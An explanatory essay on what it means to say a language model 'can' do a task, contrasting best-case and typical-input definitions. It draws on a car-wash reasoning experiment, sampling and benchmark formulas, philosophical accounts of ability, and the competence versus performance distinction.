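# Best-case and typical-input definitions of what a language model can do

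## What does it mean to say a language model can do a task?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and much of the public discussion of them is about what they can do, such as pass a bar exam, repair software, or help someone make a weapon. People who say that a model "can" do a task may mean that there is some way of running it that gets it to succeed, or that it succeeds on what its users ordinarily write. A model can succeed when run in a particular way and still fail on ordinary users' inputs.

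A small example is a question that spread across social media in February 2026: should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? They should drive, because the car has to be there. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Model Says Walk* that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, and that in a later check of 53 models, only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

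Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put the question, with the distance raised to 100 metres, to one model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model never recommended driving in 20 attempts at the bare question. Jo then added a few lines of instructions before the same question. The instructions cast the model as an expert adviser and told it to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order, a scheme people use to prepare for job interviews. They did not mention cars. The model now recommended driving in 17 of 20 attempts, and in all 20 once Jo also added a description of the user and some background on her day. With the adviser role but not the four-step scheme, the model again recommended driving in none of 20 attempts.

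So can Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer the car-wash question? On the best-case definition it can. A model can do a task, in this sense, if it succeeds under at least one permitted set of conditions, and Jo found such a set. On the typical-input definition it cannot, because here a model has to succeed often enough on the inputs its users ordinarily give it, and a person with a dirty car is unlikely to type out a reasoning scheme first. (Jo did not collect real users' messages, so the bare question is standing in for them.)

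The restriction to permitted instructions matters because an instruction to answer "drive" whatever the question would also have scored 20 out of 20, and nobody would count that as an ability. Li and colleagues raise a subtler worry, that a model may recommend driving because it is usually the safe recommendation, not because the car has to be at the car wash. They therefore pair each question with a second version in which the hidden requirement no longer applies, for instance because the person is going to the car wash to buy a gift card. On 100 such pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with no special instructions, chose the more demanding action in 94% of trials when the requirement held and in 23% when it did not. Human raters chose it in about 96% and 10%, respectively.

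Jo ran no such twin, so some of the 17 successes could be habit. But in all 17, the model first described the task as getting the car to the car wash, which is evidence against habit. The study is a pilot by one independent researcher who tested one model on one question, but it is adequate as an illustration.

### From input to output

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, define a function that takes a list of tokens and returns a score for every token in the vocabulary. A second step turns the scores into probabilities:

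p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens j, and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the only candidates are "drive" and "walk", and "drive" scores one point higher. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "drive" is 73%. At 0.7, the value Jo used, it is 81%, and the probability approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. The software then chooses a token at random, weighted by these probabilities, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes. It adds the token to the text and runs the function again on the longer text. This process is called sampling, and it is why the same input can produce "drive" one time and "walk" the next.

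Each token a model samples becomes part of the text from which it computes the next one, so an early token can settle the answer. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), a follow-up on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, reports a reply that began "Short answer: Walk." and only then worked out, correctly, that the car had to be at the car wash.

Setting the temperature to zero should, in theory, make a model's completions repeatable, but in practice it does not quite do so. Servers process different people's requests in batches, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that the make-up of a batch can alter the low-level arithmetic enough to change a completion. Providers may also replace the model behind a name without announcing it. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the arithmetic effect across several processors and models and found it negligible for tokens with a probability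 near 0 or 1, but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Repeated runs should therefore mostly agree when one token is much more probable than the others, but may not when the probabilities are close to evenly split.

For these reasons evaluators count successes over repeated runs. A model that recommended driving one time in ten would still fail twenty times in a row about 12% of the time, so Jo's zero successes in twenty runs mean that the model rarely or never recommends driving. Scoring can also introduce errors. Jo's first scoring program searched replies for the words "walk" and "drive", marked every reply that discussed both as ambiguous, and gave all conditions 0%. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats one failed item as an observation that unstable generation, ambiguous wording or a misread answer might explain. It uses the word "capability" only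 for a stable pattern over groups of similar items.

### Queries, inputs and benchmarks

A query is one instance of a task, such as the sum 23 + 34, regardless of how it is worded for the model. The input is the full text the model receives. One query can be turned into any number of inputs, such as the bare sum, a polite question, or the sum after five worked examples. Jo's experiment used one query and six inputs.

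The elicitation conditions are everything an experimenter chooses when running a model on a query: the wording, examples, temperature and other sampling settings, any tools, and the software that connects them. These choices interact in ways that are easy to miss. In the follow-up study, Jo fixed the temperature at 0.7, which switched off extended thinking (a mode in which the model generates reasoning before its answer) on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The results therefore describe the model without that mode.

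A task also covers more than any one query. Li and colleagues wrote 142 everyday questions with a hidden requirement, including some of the car-wash type, where an object has to be present at the destination. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 60% of that type correctly. That is poor for questions this easy, but far better than the 0 out of 20 on the car wash question itself, so it would have been wrong to infer from that question alone that the model cannot handle such questions.

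A benchmark consists of a fixed set of queries, a way of presenting them and a rule for scoring the answers. A model's score depends heavily on which queries are included. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,145 requests that cannot be carried out as stated, such as moving water with a slotted spoon, and added numbers that could prompt a calculation. They deliberately kept items on which a strong model failed. The best of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised the problem and declined to go along with it in 54.8% of cases. Li and colleagues did not filter their 142 questions in this way, and the 14 models they tested averaged 84.2%. The models and the form of the questions also differ, so the gap does not isolate the effect of filtering. Wu, Xue and colleagues state that their benchmark does not estimate how often such failures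 occur in everyday use, and Li and colleagues' average does not estimate this either.

### What surrounds the weights

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In a second stage, called post-training, they train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings or automatic checks of its own outputs. Post-training changes the model's weights, turning a program that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests.

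A system prompt is text that whoever deploys the model puts before the user's message, usually where the user can't see it. It doesn't change the model's weights. Jo's lines about situation, task, action and result were a system prompt.

A harness is the software around a model that feeds it inputs, manages the text it has to work with and gives it tools, such as one for running code. A harness lets a model work through many steps towards a goal, and the combination is then called an agent. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, tested ten models on 100 problems in which the agent has to convince a checking program, by a fixed protocol, that its answer is right. They ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in DeepSeek's own harness and most of the others in OpenAI's Codex, and they attribute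 each score to the agent as a whole. Over three runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol solved an average of 62 problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra solved 41. Those two shared a harness, so the difference probably comes from the models. Sol and the Claude models ran in different harnesses, so a difference between their scores could come from the models, the harnesses or both.

The same study gives an idea of how often models make mistakes outside the reasoning itself. On the 40 problems that needed several rounds of exchange with the checker, Terra made an error in following the protocol or using the tools in 45% of its runs. Sol failed in eight cases despite finding the right method, and Terra did so in seven.

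### Weights, product and person

The subject of a "can" claim is often unclear. "Claude can do this" may refer to the weights, a product built on them, or what a person manages to do with the product.

Jo's follow-up separates the first two. InterviewMate is a job-interview coaching product that runs on Claude, and its system prompt includes the four-step scheme among more than 60 lines about style, length and how to handle numbers. With the original ten-line prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in 100 out of 100 attempts. With InterviewMate's prompt, the same model answered correctly in 0 of 20 attempts with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. Jo attributes the drop to instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which put the conclusion before the reasoning. The reply that opened with "Walk" fits this explanation, but the study's three conditions do not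 isolate that instruction from the rest of the prompt. Whatever the cause, "Claude Sonnet 4.6 can answer this" and "InterviewMate can answer this" are different claims, and on these figures only the first looks true.

Many products also have filters that block certain requests or replies, so users don't get some of the output the weights would have produced. A product can do more than its weights alone if it comes with a search engine or a calculator.

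In the first study, Jo followed each wrong answer by asking the model how the car would get washed if its owner walked. Without any system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected itself 95% of the time. A user who pushes back can therefore get the right answer from a model that never gives it first, although Jo concedes that this particular question nearly gives away the solution. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) examined a sample of real conversations from WildChat, a large public collection, and found that expert users refine their goals, check replies and steer the conversation, while less expert users tend to accept what they get. The experts also encountered more failures. The paper argues that the user generally determines whether anyone notices a failure and whether the conversation recovers from it.

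### Who makes these claims

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes two main uses for findings about what a system can do. Developers and regulators use them to judge whether the system is safe to deploy, and organisations that might adopt it use them to judge whether it can take over a particular job. Carro and colleagues set aside studies of how much a system helps its users, which are about people and need human participants.

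Safety evaluators, working for developers or independently, look for abilities that could cause serious harm. Their findings help companies decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Developers also use patterns of failure to help decide what to train on next. Regulators decide where to intervene, and Carro and colleagues note that several provisions of the European Union's AI Act draw on benchmarks. Buyers decide whether to use a model for a piece of work, and which product to choose.

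Cognitive scientists ask whether a failure comes from missing knowledge or from something that kept the knowledge from being used, a distinction psychologists and linguists call competence versus performance. To test this, Wu and colleagues took cases in which a model had noticed that a request was impossible but complied anyway, and asked about the underlying fact without the original request. All four models they tested this way answered correctly more than 90% of the time. One of them, GLM-5.1 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had avoided the trap in only 27.1% of the original items. The 90% figure matters most to someone studying what the model knows, while someone considering it for use with customers will start from the 27.1% and then need to find out how often customers make similar requests.

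## How are the two definitions stated exactly?

Both definitions start from the same number, the chance s(q, c) that a model succeeds on query q under elicitation conditions c. In Jo's car-wash experiment, the four-step scheme raised it from about 0 to about 85%. Most tasks cover many queries. If there are N of them and all count equally, the model's average success under conditions c is

A(c) = (1/N) Σ s(q, c)

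where the sum runs over the queries. The best-case score is the highest average that any permitted conditions reach:

Best = max A(c), with c ranging over the permitted conditions

The typical-input score weights each set of conditions by u(c), the share of users who supply it:

Typical = Σ u(c) A(c)

To turn a score into a yes or no, someone has to choose a threshold, such as 90%, and count any model that reaches it as able to do the task.

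Take an invented model whose users word their requests in one of three ways:

| Wording | Success rate | Share of users | Contribution to the typical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30% | 80% | 24 points |
| Structured | 60% | 15% | 9 points |
| Expert template | 95% | 5% | 4.75 points |

The best-case score is 95%, because the expert template is one of the permitted wordings. The typical-input score is 37.75%. At a threshold of 90%, the model can do the task under the best-case definition but not under the typical-input definition. The same is true at any threshold between 38% and 95%. At 30%, the model can do the task under both definitions.

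### One wording for every query, or the best for each

In the best-case formula, one set of conditions has to serve every query. An evaluator could instead pick the best conditions for each query separately and then average:

Best per query = (1/N) Σ max s(q, c)

This score is never lower than the best-case score, because the best conditions for a single query do at least as well on it as any conditions shared across queries. Suppose half of a task's queries need arithmetic and half need recall. When asked to show its working, the model scores 90% on arithmetic and 50% on recall. When asked for a bare answer, it scores 50% on arithmetic and 90% on recall. Either wording averages 70%, but using the better one for each query gives 90%.

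Scoring a model with the best wording for each question is fair if whoever picks the wording can tell arithmetic from recall without knowing the answers, but not if the choice of wording gives the answer away. On a four-option test with the right answers spread evenly, the instructions "answer A", "answer B", "answer C" and "answer D" each score 25%. Picking the best of the four for each question scores 100%, even if the model ignores the questions.

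Users may choose their wording to suit each query. The typical-input formula then becomes Σ u(q, c) s(q, c), where u(q, c) is the share of use in which query q arrives under conditions c. If everyone asked the model to show its working on arithmetic and give only the answer on recall, the typical score would be 90%, above the best-case score of 70%. The best-case score is guaranteed to be at least as high as the typical score only if wording is unrelated to query, the test uses the same mix of queries as users do, and the test permits everything users do.

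The highest score from a search over wordings is also partly luck. If an evaluator tries 50 wordings on 100 queries each, and every wording has a true success rate of 50% with independent errors, the highest score will average about 61%. The evaluator can remove this bias by choosing the wording on one set of queries and scoring it on another.

### Thresholds and quantiles

In the invented example, most users get a 30% success rate, a few get 95%, and nobody gets 38%. An evaluator can show this variation by choosing a success rate and reporting the share of users who reach it. Here, 20% of users reach a success rate of 50%, and 5% reach 90%.

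A quantile definition instead fixes a share of users, starting with the best served, and gives the success rate that all of them reach. The best-served 5% get a success rate of at least 95%, the best-served 20% get at least 60%, and the best-served half get at least 30%. As the share shrinks, the quantile rises to the best case among the wordings that people use, and at a share of 100% it is the worst case among them.

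Averaging over queries loses information too. An average of 50% could mean that the model always solves half the queries and never solves the rest, or that it solves every query half the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), which studies how reinforcement learning improves reasoning, therefore classifies each query separately. For some queries, the chance of success is below a threshold so close to zero that success is practically impossible. For others, it is above a second, higher threshold, which the paper uses to separate stable ability from lucky guesses. The model is still learning to solve the queries in between.

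The higher threshold matters because repetition can turn a small chance of success into a large one. A model with a 1% chance of answering a query correctly has a 63% chance of getting it right at least once in 100 attempts. If the permitted conditions include 100 attempts and a program that recognises the right answer, the best-case score on that query is 63%.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as present if a model's average performance over a range of queries and prompts is significantly above a baseline and remains so when the wording changes slightly. This is closer to the typical-input definition, although the range of prompts need not reflect what users write. The paper also keeps a version of the best-case definition, calling a capability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity while it runs) can bring it out. It calls a capability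 absent if the model would need more training.

### Harding and Sharadin's account

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) ask when a claim about a model's abilities is true. They define "the model" as the function that its weights compute and count everything else as a condition, including the wording, the temperature and the program that cuts text into tokens. They start from what they call the orthodox analysis, on which a model can do a task if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds across the task's queries. In the notation above, this means that Best reaches the threshold. They suggest that machine-learning practitioners work with this conception, though *The Master Key Hypothesis* is at least one exception.

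Harding and Sharadin require three things of any account of what a model can do, which they call reliability, competence versus performance, and non-coincidence. To show why reliability matters, they invent a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token uniformly at random. UNIFORM could produce any correct proof, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of producing a particular ten-token answer is 1 in 10^50, and hardly anyone would say it can do the task.

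Competence versus performance is the requirement that a model's abilities stay the same when an evaluator changes the prompt, just as a person who can recognise forged vases keeps that ability when the lights go out. The orthodox analysis allows for this because a model that fails under one set of conditions might succeed under another.

Harding and Sharadin think it fails to meet non-coincidence, the requirement that accidental success should not count. Suppose Kevin sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake, but only because he memorised the test vases or because the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. His success does not show that he can detect forgeries. Harding and Sharadin also point to BERT, an older language model that did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers found that much of its success came from shortcuts, such as checking whether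 the two sentences shared words, and its performance fell on examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

Their simplest example works like an instruction to answer "drive" to the car-wash question: a prompt tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. By itself this doesn't refute the orthodox analysis, because the same instruction fails on 23 + 35 and so isn't reliable across sums. But Harding and Sharadin let a prompting strategy be any rule that turns queries into inputs. A rule that writes the right answer into every input would score 100% on every sum. (Allowing any rule at all also removes the difference between the best case and the best per query, since a rule can give each query its own wording.)

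They solve this by adding an if-clause. A model can do a task if there are conditions under which the following holds reliably across queries: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at the task, the model succeeds. They describe a model whose output is best explained this way as "trying", without claiming that models have intentions.

An evaluator can test whether a model is trying by changing the input. The output should change when the query changes in a relevant way and stay the same when only the phrasing changes. The "output 57" prompt fails the first part of this test, because the answer is still 57 when 24 replaces 23. A prompt that asks for a random number between 50 and 60 may produce 57, but it fails the second part, because the answer is likely to change when "plus" replaces the plus sign. Li and colleagues' paired questions apply the first part of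 the test.

The test can mislead when a change to the query leaves the answer the same. For example, a model that adds correctly would seem insensitive to a change from 23 + 34 to 24 + 33. Harding and Sharadin note that for some tasks, such as translation, any change to the input may be relevant. They also accept that behaviour alone cannot distinguish two abilities that always produce the same outputs, and that evaluators may have to look inside the model.

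The if-clause splits success into two parts. Let a(q, c) be the chance that the model attempts the query and r(q, c) the chance that an attempt succeeds. Ignoring accidental successes, the overall success rate is s = a × r. Suppose a chat model has been trained to refuse a certain kind of request, so it attempts only 2% of them, and 90% of its attempts succeed. Its overall success rate is 1.8%. Harding and Sharadin's procedure discards the refusals and scores the rest, which gives 90%, so the model counts as able to do the task if the threshold is 90%. But they warn against drawing conclusions when a model attempts only a narrow range of queries.

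This split lets them distinguish the effects of different techniques. Worked examples in the input raise a, in part, by getting the model to attempt the intended task rather than another one. Asking the model to reason step by step raises r. They argue that training on human ratings mostly lowers a for harmful requests and leaves r unchanged, which would explain why a clever prompt can still produce the harmful behaviour.

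Harding and Sharadin also define a deployment-specific ability. An evaluator takes queries like those the product will receive, holds fixed whatever the developer controls, and varies only what users can vary, which is usually the wording. This is still a best-case measure. In the invented example, any user may type the expert template, so the score is 95%, not 38%. The two definitions agree only where users have no choice of wording, as in a customer-service tool that offers a menu of questions. To estimate how often a model will do something in practice, they recommend separately measuring how often it tries.

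### Luck and control

On the simplest philosophical analysis of "can", the possibility analysis, someone can do something if her doing it is compatible with the relevant facts about her and her surroundings. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, object with the example of Susie, a small child who hardly ever hits the dartboard but says she can hit the bullseye. Nothing about her or the board rules out a bullseye, so her claim is true on the possibility analysis, yet it isn't clearly true.

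Applied to a model, the possibility analysis requires only that s(q, c) be above zero under some conditions. It is a best-case definition without a success threshold, and UNIFORM would satisfy it. Harding and Sharadin's orthodox analysis takes its name from this tradition but is stricter, because it requires reliable success. *Ability and Possibility* argues that many of the possibility analysis's problems arise because it treats accidental performance as proof of ability.

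Kenny (1976), in *Human abilities and dynamic modalities*, asked whether "can", in the sense of ability, follows the same formal rules as "possibly". Mandelkern and colleagues discuss an objection they credit to him, in which Leo can draw a card that is red or black from a pack. If ability were a kind of possibility, it would follow that he can draw a red card or that he can draw a black one, but he has no control over the colour. Similarly, a model that guesses on a four-option test can pick one of the options, but it doesn't follow that it can pick the right one.

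However, there is a case for counting lucky successes. In *Abilities and Success*, Boylan (2019) describes a terrible darts player who hits a bullseye by luck. Because he hit it, it seems he must have been able to hit it on that throw. In a later paper of his own, Mandelkern argues that people's judgements about how probable ability claims are support this inference and count against the idea that ability requires control.

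This dispute matters less for models than it might seem, because it concerns single occasions and claims about models are nearly always general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) notes that someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll it in a simple sense, but not in the sense that requires control. It also distinguishes abilities that a person can use in many circumstances from local ones, such as that of a tennis player who can serve only when there is no wind or distraction. The best-case definition counts an ability however local it is, while the typical-input definition requires the model to succeed in enough of the circumstances its users create.

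### Trying, and never trying

Harding and Sharadin's if-clause comes from another old proposal, the conditional analysis, on which being able to do something means that you would do it if you tried. Mandelkern and colleagues collect counterexamples. A skilled golfer may be able to make an easy shot and still miss when he tries. A man with a phobia of red sweets may be unable to take one, although he would succeed if he tried.

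Harding and Sharadin raise a version of the phobia case against their own account. They imagine a model whose training against hate speech worked so well that it never attempts any, even when given prompts designed to provoke it. It seems natural to say that the training removed the ability. Yet the model might still produce hate speech if it tried, and Harding and Sharadin are unsure whether that claim has a definite truth value. Their procedure can't settle the matter because it scores only attempts, and with no attempts the success rate is zero divided by zero.

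Harding and Sharadin suggest replacing the conditional analysis with the act conditional analysis from Mandelkern and colleagues. On this view, someone can do a thing if some action is practically available to her and she would do the thing if she tried that action. For a model, Harding and Sharadin propose measuring an action's availability by the probability that the model produces text that carries it out. The perfectly trained model gives hate speech practically no probability, so producing it is not practically available to the model, and the model lacks the ability to do so.

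Requiring the action to be available gives the natural verdict, but it also makes the definition depend again on how often a model attempts a task, which the if-clause had usefully set aside. Whether the model that attempts 2% of requests passes now depends on how probable an action must be to count as available. Requiring a minimum for a and a threshold for r is close to the orthodox analysis, with a lower threshold for overall success and a check against coincidence.

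The case is harder if a very small amount of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, brings the hate speech back. Harding and Sharadin count the fine-tuned model as a different model, but they also accept that recovering the ability with so little training is indirect evidence that the original model had it. The original would then lack the ability under the repaired definition, despite evidence suggesting that it had it.

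### Buttons, lifts and success rates

Whether an action is available to a person depends partly on what they know. Mandelkern and colleagues imagine Lizzie in a rapidly descending plane, in front of 100 buttons. One turns on the autopilot and the others ignite the fuel. If Lizzie tells the crew that she can turn on the autopilot, they will rightly blame her when they find out that she doesn't know which button to press. But an onlooker who knows the right button could say that she can do it and only has to press that one. Mandelkern and colleagues call Lizzie's claim false or indeterminate on a subjective reading, which depends on what she knows, and true on an objective reading, which depends on all the facts.

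The expert template in the invented example is like the right button. Every user could type it, so on the objective reading every user can get the model to succeed 95% of the time, while on the subjective reading only the 5% of users who know the template can.

*Agentive Modals* also covers things that cannot try. It interprets "This elevator is able to carry three thousand pounds" as a claim about the people who operate the elevator. The claim is that enough normal people, in normal situations, have some action available by which they can get the elevator to carry that load. If a claim about a language model works in the same way, the relevant number is the share of users who have a successful wording available. With the success threshold set at 90%, that share is 5% on the subjective reading and 100% on the objective one. The theory therefore doesn't favor either definition, but it helps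 explain why both are natural uses of "can".

How many cases are enough depends on the task. Mandelkern and colleagues accept that the basketball player Stephen Curry can make a very difficult kind of shot even if he makes it only half the time. By the same reasoning, a 38% success rate might be enough for open problems in mathematics but far too low for adding up invoices.

Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, defines ability in terms of a success rate. A person has the ability to do something if she does it in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to. Context determines which situations are relevant and what proportion is sufficient. Jaster calls this proportion the modal success rate and distinguishes it from the person's track record, which covers only what has actually happened and is evidence for the modal success rate. Logs of a model's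 conversations are a track record. A model that happened to receive only easy queries last month would have a good track record for that month without being any more capable.

Of these accounts, Jaster's is the closest to the typical-input definition if the relevant situations are those in which ordinary people use the model. On her account, one success under ideal conditions is rarely enough. If the context is a laboratory test with expert prompts, however, fewer situations are relevant and her account moves closer to the best-case definition. She counts only situations in which the person intends to act, which plays the same role as Harding and Sharadin's "trying", so refusals would not count as failures. Storrs‑Fox (2023), in *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility*, argues that the proportion of failed attempts, on any plausible version of that measure, is the wrong way to measure how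 fallible an ability is. If that is correct, a success rate is at most evidence of how dependable an ability is.

### How much help is too much?

If the permitted conditions are unlimited, the best-case definition is trivial, because almost any model counts as able to do almost any task. For example, an evaluator could put a table of all 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers into the input and reuse that input for every query, or add a calculator to the harness to do the adding.

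Harding and Sharadin's test for trying detects some of these cases. With the table, changing 23 to 24 makes the model look up a different row and answer 58, as it would if it had added, and rewording the question makes no difference. The tester also has to think of altering an entry in the table. The question stays the same, so a model that adds would still answer 57, while one that looks up the answer would change it. The calculator passes however the tester changes the question. Harding and Sharadin say that especially complex software around a model may amount to a new model, but a calculator is not complex. Their if-clause excludes success that has nothing to do with the task, but doesn't specify how much of the task something other than the model may do.

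Partial solutions fall between a hint and the full answer. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which concerns models that process images as well as text, handles them by giving a model three scores on one task. Suppose the task is to say which of two bars in a chart is taller, which requires reading their heights first. The paper's "natural capability" is the model's success rate without help. Its "intrinsic capability" is the rate when the evaluator supplies the correct heights, and its "resilience capability" is the rate when the evaluator supplies wrong ones. Separate scores make it clear that supplying the correct heights tests whether the model can compare them, not whether it can read the chart.

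A best-case claim therefore needs a list of permitted conditions. A sensible list would at least exclude anything that depends on knowing the answers and name any tools as part of the system under test. Two evaluators with different lists can reach different verdicts on the same model without either making a mistake.

### When the users change

The typical-input definition avoids the problem of prompts that contain the answer, since users seldom know the answer when they ask. Its weakness is that the score can change while the model stays the same. If the developer of the invented model changes its product to put every request through the expert template, the typical score rises from 38% to 95%, and the model now meets a 90% threshold. The product has gained an ability, but it would be strange to say that the weights have, because they haven't changed.

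Users can also change the score by changing what they ask. People who learn that a model is bad at a task may stop asking for it, which raises the model's average even though the model hasn't improved. A model has no users before release, so its developer has to guess what share of requests each task will make up.

For these reasons, a typical-input score needs a specified user group and date. If a company's staff will all use the expert template and its queries resemble those in the test, it should expect about 95%, and the 38% describes only other people's use of the model.

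## What do linguistics and psychology say about ability and behaviour?

A success rate records behaviour, which linguists call performance. They have long been more interested in competence, the knowledge behind what speakers say. Psychologists who study work distinguish between what people do at their best and what they do on an ordinary day. Researchers have applied the linguists' distinction to language models, though they disagree about whether it fits. The psychologists' distinction is closer to the difference between the best-case and typical-input definitions, but it relies on people's varying motivation, which may have no equivalent in a model.

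### What Chomsky's distinction was for

Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance in 1965. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes competence as a speaker's idealised knowledge of a grammar, and performance as how that knowledge shows in use. Memory limits, distraction and slips of the tongue all affect performance. Someone who says "the keys to the cabinet is missing" probably knows that "keys" takes a plural verb and would correct the sentence on hearing it back.

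The distinction gave linguists a reason to study rules they could not observe. Chomsky rejected the view that language is a set of learned habits or responses to stimuli. He argued that people must apply unconscious rules, because they can produce and understand an unlimited number of sentences. A record of everything people say isn't enough to identify those rules, because it includes slips as well as sentences that follow the rules. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition therefore also draw on evidence from child development and evolutionary theory.

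Many linguists think the gap between competence and performance is much narrower than Chomsky's followers suppose. The philosopher Gabe Dupre argues that if the gap is wide, linguists will learn little about human competence from a model trained to predict what people write. Millière points out that part of the case for a wide gap was the claim that nobody could learn a grammar just from exposure to sentences, and language models weaken that claim. These arguments don't settle whether a model has a competence of its own.

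In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between humans and machines. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* summarises his argument that a test score may not reflect underlying competence, because experimenters administer the same task to humans and machines in different ways.

### Success without competence, and failure despite it

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, show that neither success nor failure is conclusive evidence about competence. A student may pass an exam by cheating, and one who knows the material may panic and fail. The paper defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. These definitions don't assume that a model knows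 things in the way a person does.

Millière and Rathkopf would not credit a model with competence at addition if it had only memorised a huge table of sums, because it would do well on any test taken from the table but fail on a new sum. They would credit a network that had learned a general method, even if no human adds that way.

The opposite error is to conclude from a failure that a model lacks an ability. In a well-known example, language models have often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) attributes this to models receiving text as tokens rather than letters, so the failure does not show that they can't count. The paper concludes that one isolated failure is rarely enough to rule out an ability for which there is otherwise good evidence. However, tokens excuse the failure only if the question is whether the model can count, not whether it can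 spell.

Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance to models almost entirely in one direction. Researchers ask whether a good result came from memorisation or a shortcut, but they take a bad result at face value. Psychologists who study people question both kinds of result. Millière and Rathkopf call the assumption that a failure always means the competence is missing "auxiliary oversight", because it overlooks auxiliary factors, separate from the competence being tested, that may have caused the failure. Philosopher Cameron Buckner has identified a related habit of judging other minds against an inflated picture of human ability. For example, a researcher might demand near-perfect grammar from a model while dismissing people's mistakes as mere performance errors.

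### Sentence probabilities and grammar questions

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested whether a model's answers to questions about language match what it has learned about language. Their direct method reads off the probabilities that a model assigns to text. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so its logarithm is a sum:

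log P(sentence) = Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

A model passes an item if it gives "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied". Because the sentences differ in only one word, the comparison largely cancels out the effects of length and vocabulary. Guessing would score 50%.

The alternative is to ask the model directly. Hu and Levy asked, for example, "Which sentence is a better English sentence?", with 1 and 2 as the possible answers. They call the answer a metalinguistic judgement, meaning a judgement about language. To answer correctly, a model has to favour the correct sentence, interpret the question and match that sentence to its number.

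They tested three sizes of Google's Flan-T5 and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models, all of which are now obsolete. One task was to predict the last word of 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news items from March 2023, which were too recent to have been in the training data. Another used 395 sentence pairs such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". They tested grammar with 735 pairs. Each task had three versions of the question.

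The direct method gave the best result in nearly every comparison. The few exceptions included the smallest Flan-T5 model, which predicted words best when given an instruction. Models that scored above chance on the grammar questions did better when they saw both sentences than when they judged one at a time. In general, the less a question resembled plain next-word prediction, the less the answers agreed with the probabilities.

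Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a grammar question is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the grammatical pattern. They suggest that if models have a competence distinct from their performance, it is the information in the probabilities the models assign to sentences. But outsiders often can't measure these probabilities. Hu and Levy had to leave out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for them, and OpenAI restricted access to those of another model two days before a conference accepted the paper.

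### Task demands and smaller models

Developmental psychologists call what the grammar questions add a "task demand", a challenge that comes with a test but is unrelated to the ability the test is meant to measure. For example, infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, although they can't yet say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand. Using larger numbers in an arithmetic test makes the arithmetic itself harder, whereas turning the sums into stories changes the task demands.

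Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, predicted that task demands would hurt weaker models more, just as they hurt younger children more. They tested 13 openly available models that had not been post-trained, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). In two tasks, they compared having the model write an answer freely with a forced choice, in which the evaluator checks which of several listed answers the model assigns the highest probability. In two others, they compared asking metalinguistic questions with measuring probabilities directly.

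A forced choice is easier for a model than free writing. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 5%, the only listed alternative 1%, and all other possible responses a combined 94%. It passes the forced choice, but when it writes freely, it produces the right answer in only about one attempt in 20.

Hu and Frank measured the difference between the two methods in log odds, except for word prediction, where they used log probabilities:

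gap = log[e / (1 − e)] − log[h / (1 − h)]

Here e is the accuracy on the easier version and h is the accuracy on the harder one. If a small model scored 80% and 60%, the gap would be 0.98. If a large one scored 95% and 90%, it would be 0.75. Log odds allow for the fact that a model close to 100% has little room to improve, so the two gaps are more alike in log odds than in percentage points, where they are 20 and 5.

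The gap shrank as models got larger on number-pattern analogies (p = 0.009), word prediction (p = 0.005) and grammar, though the grammar result was only just significant (p = 0.046). The Pythia models mostly did not follow this pattern, perhaps because their training data contained much less text. Hu and Frank also tested one model, OLMo 7B, at ten points during its training. On both tasks they tried, the easier method revealed the ability earlier.

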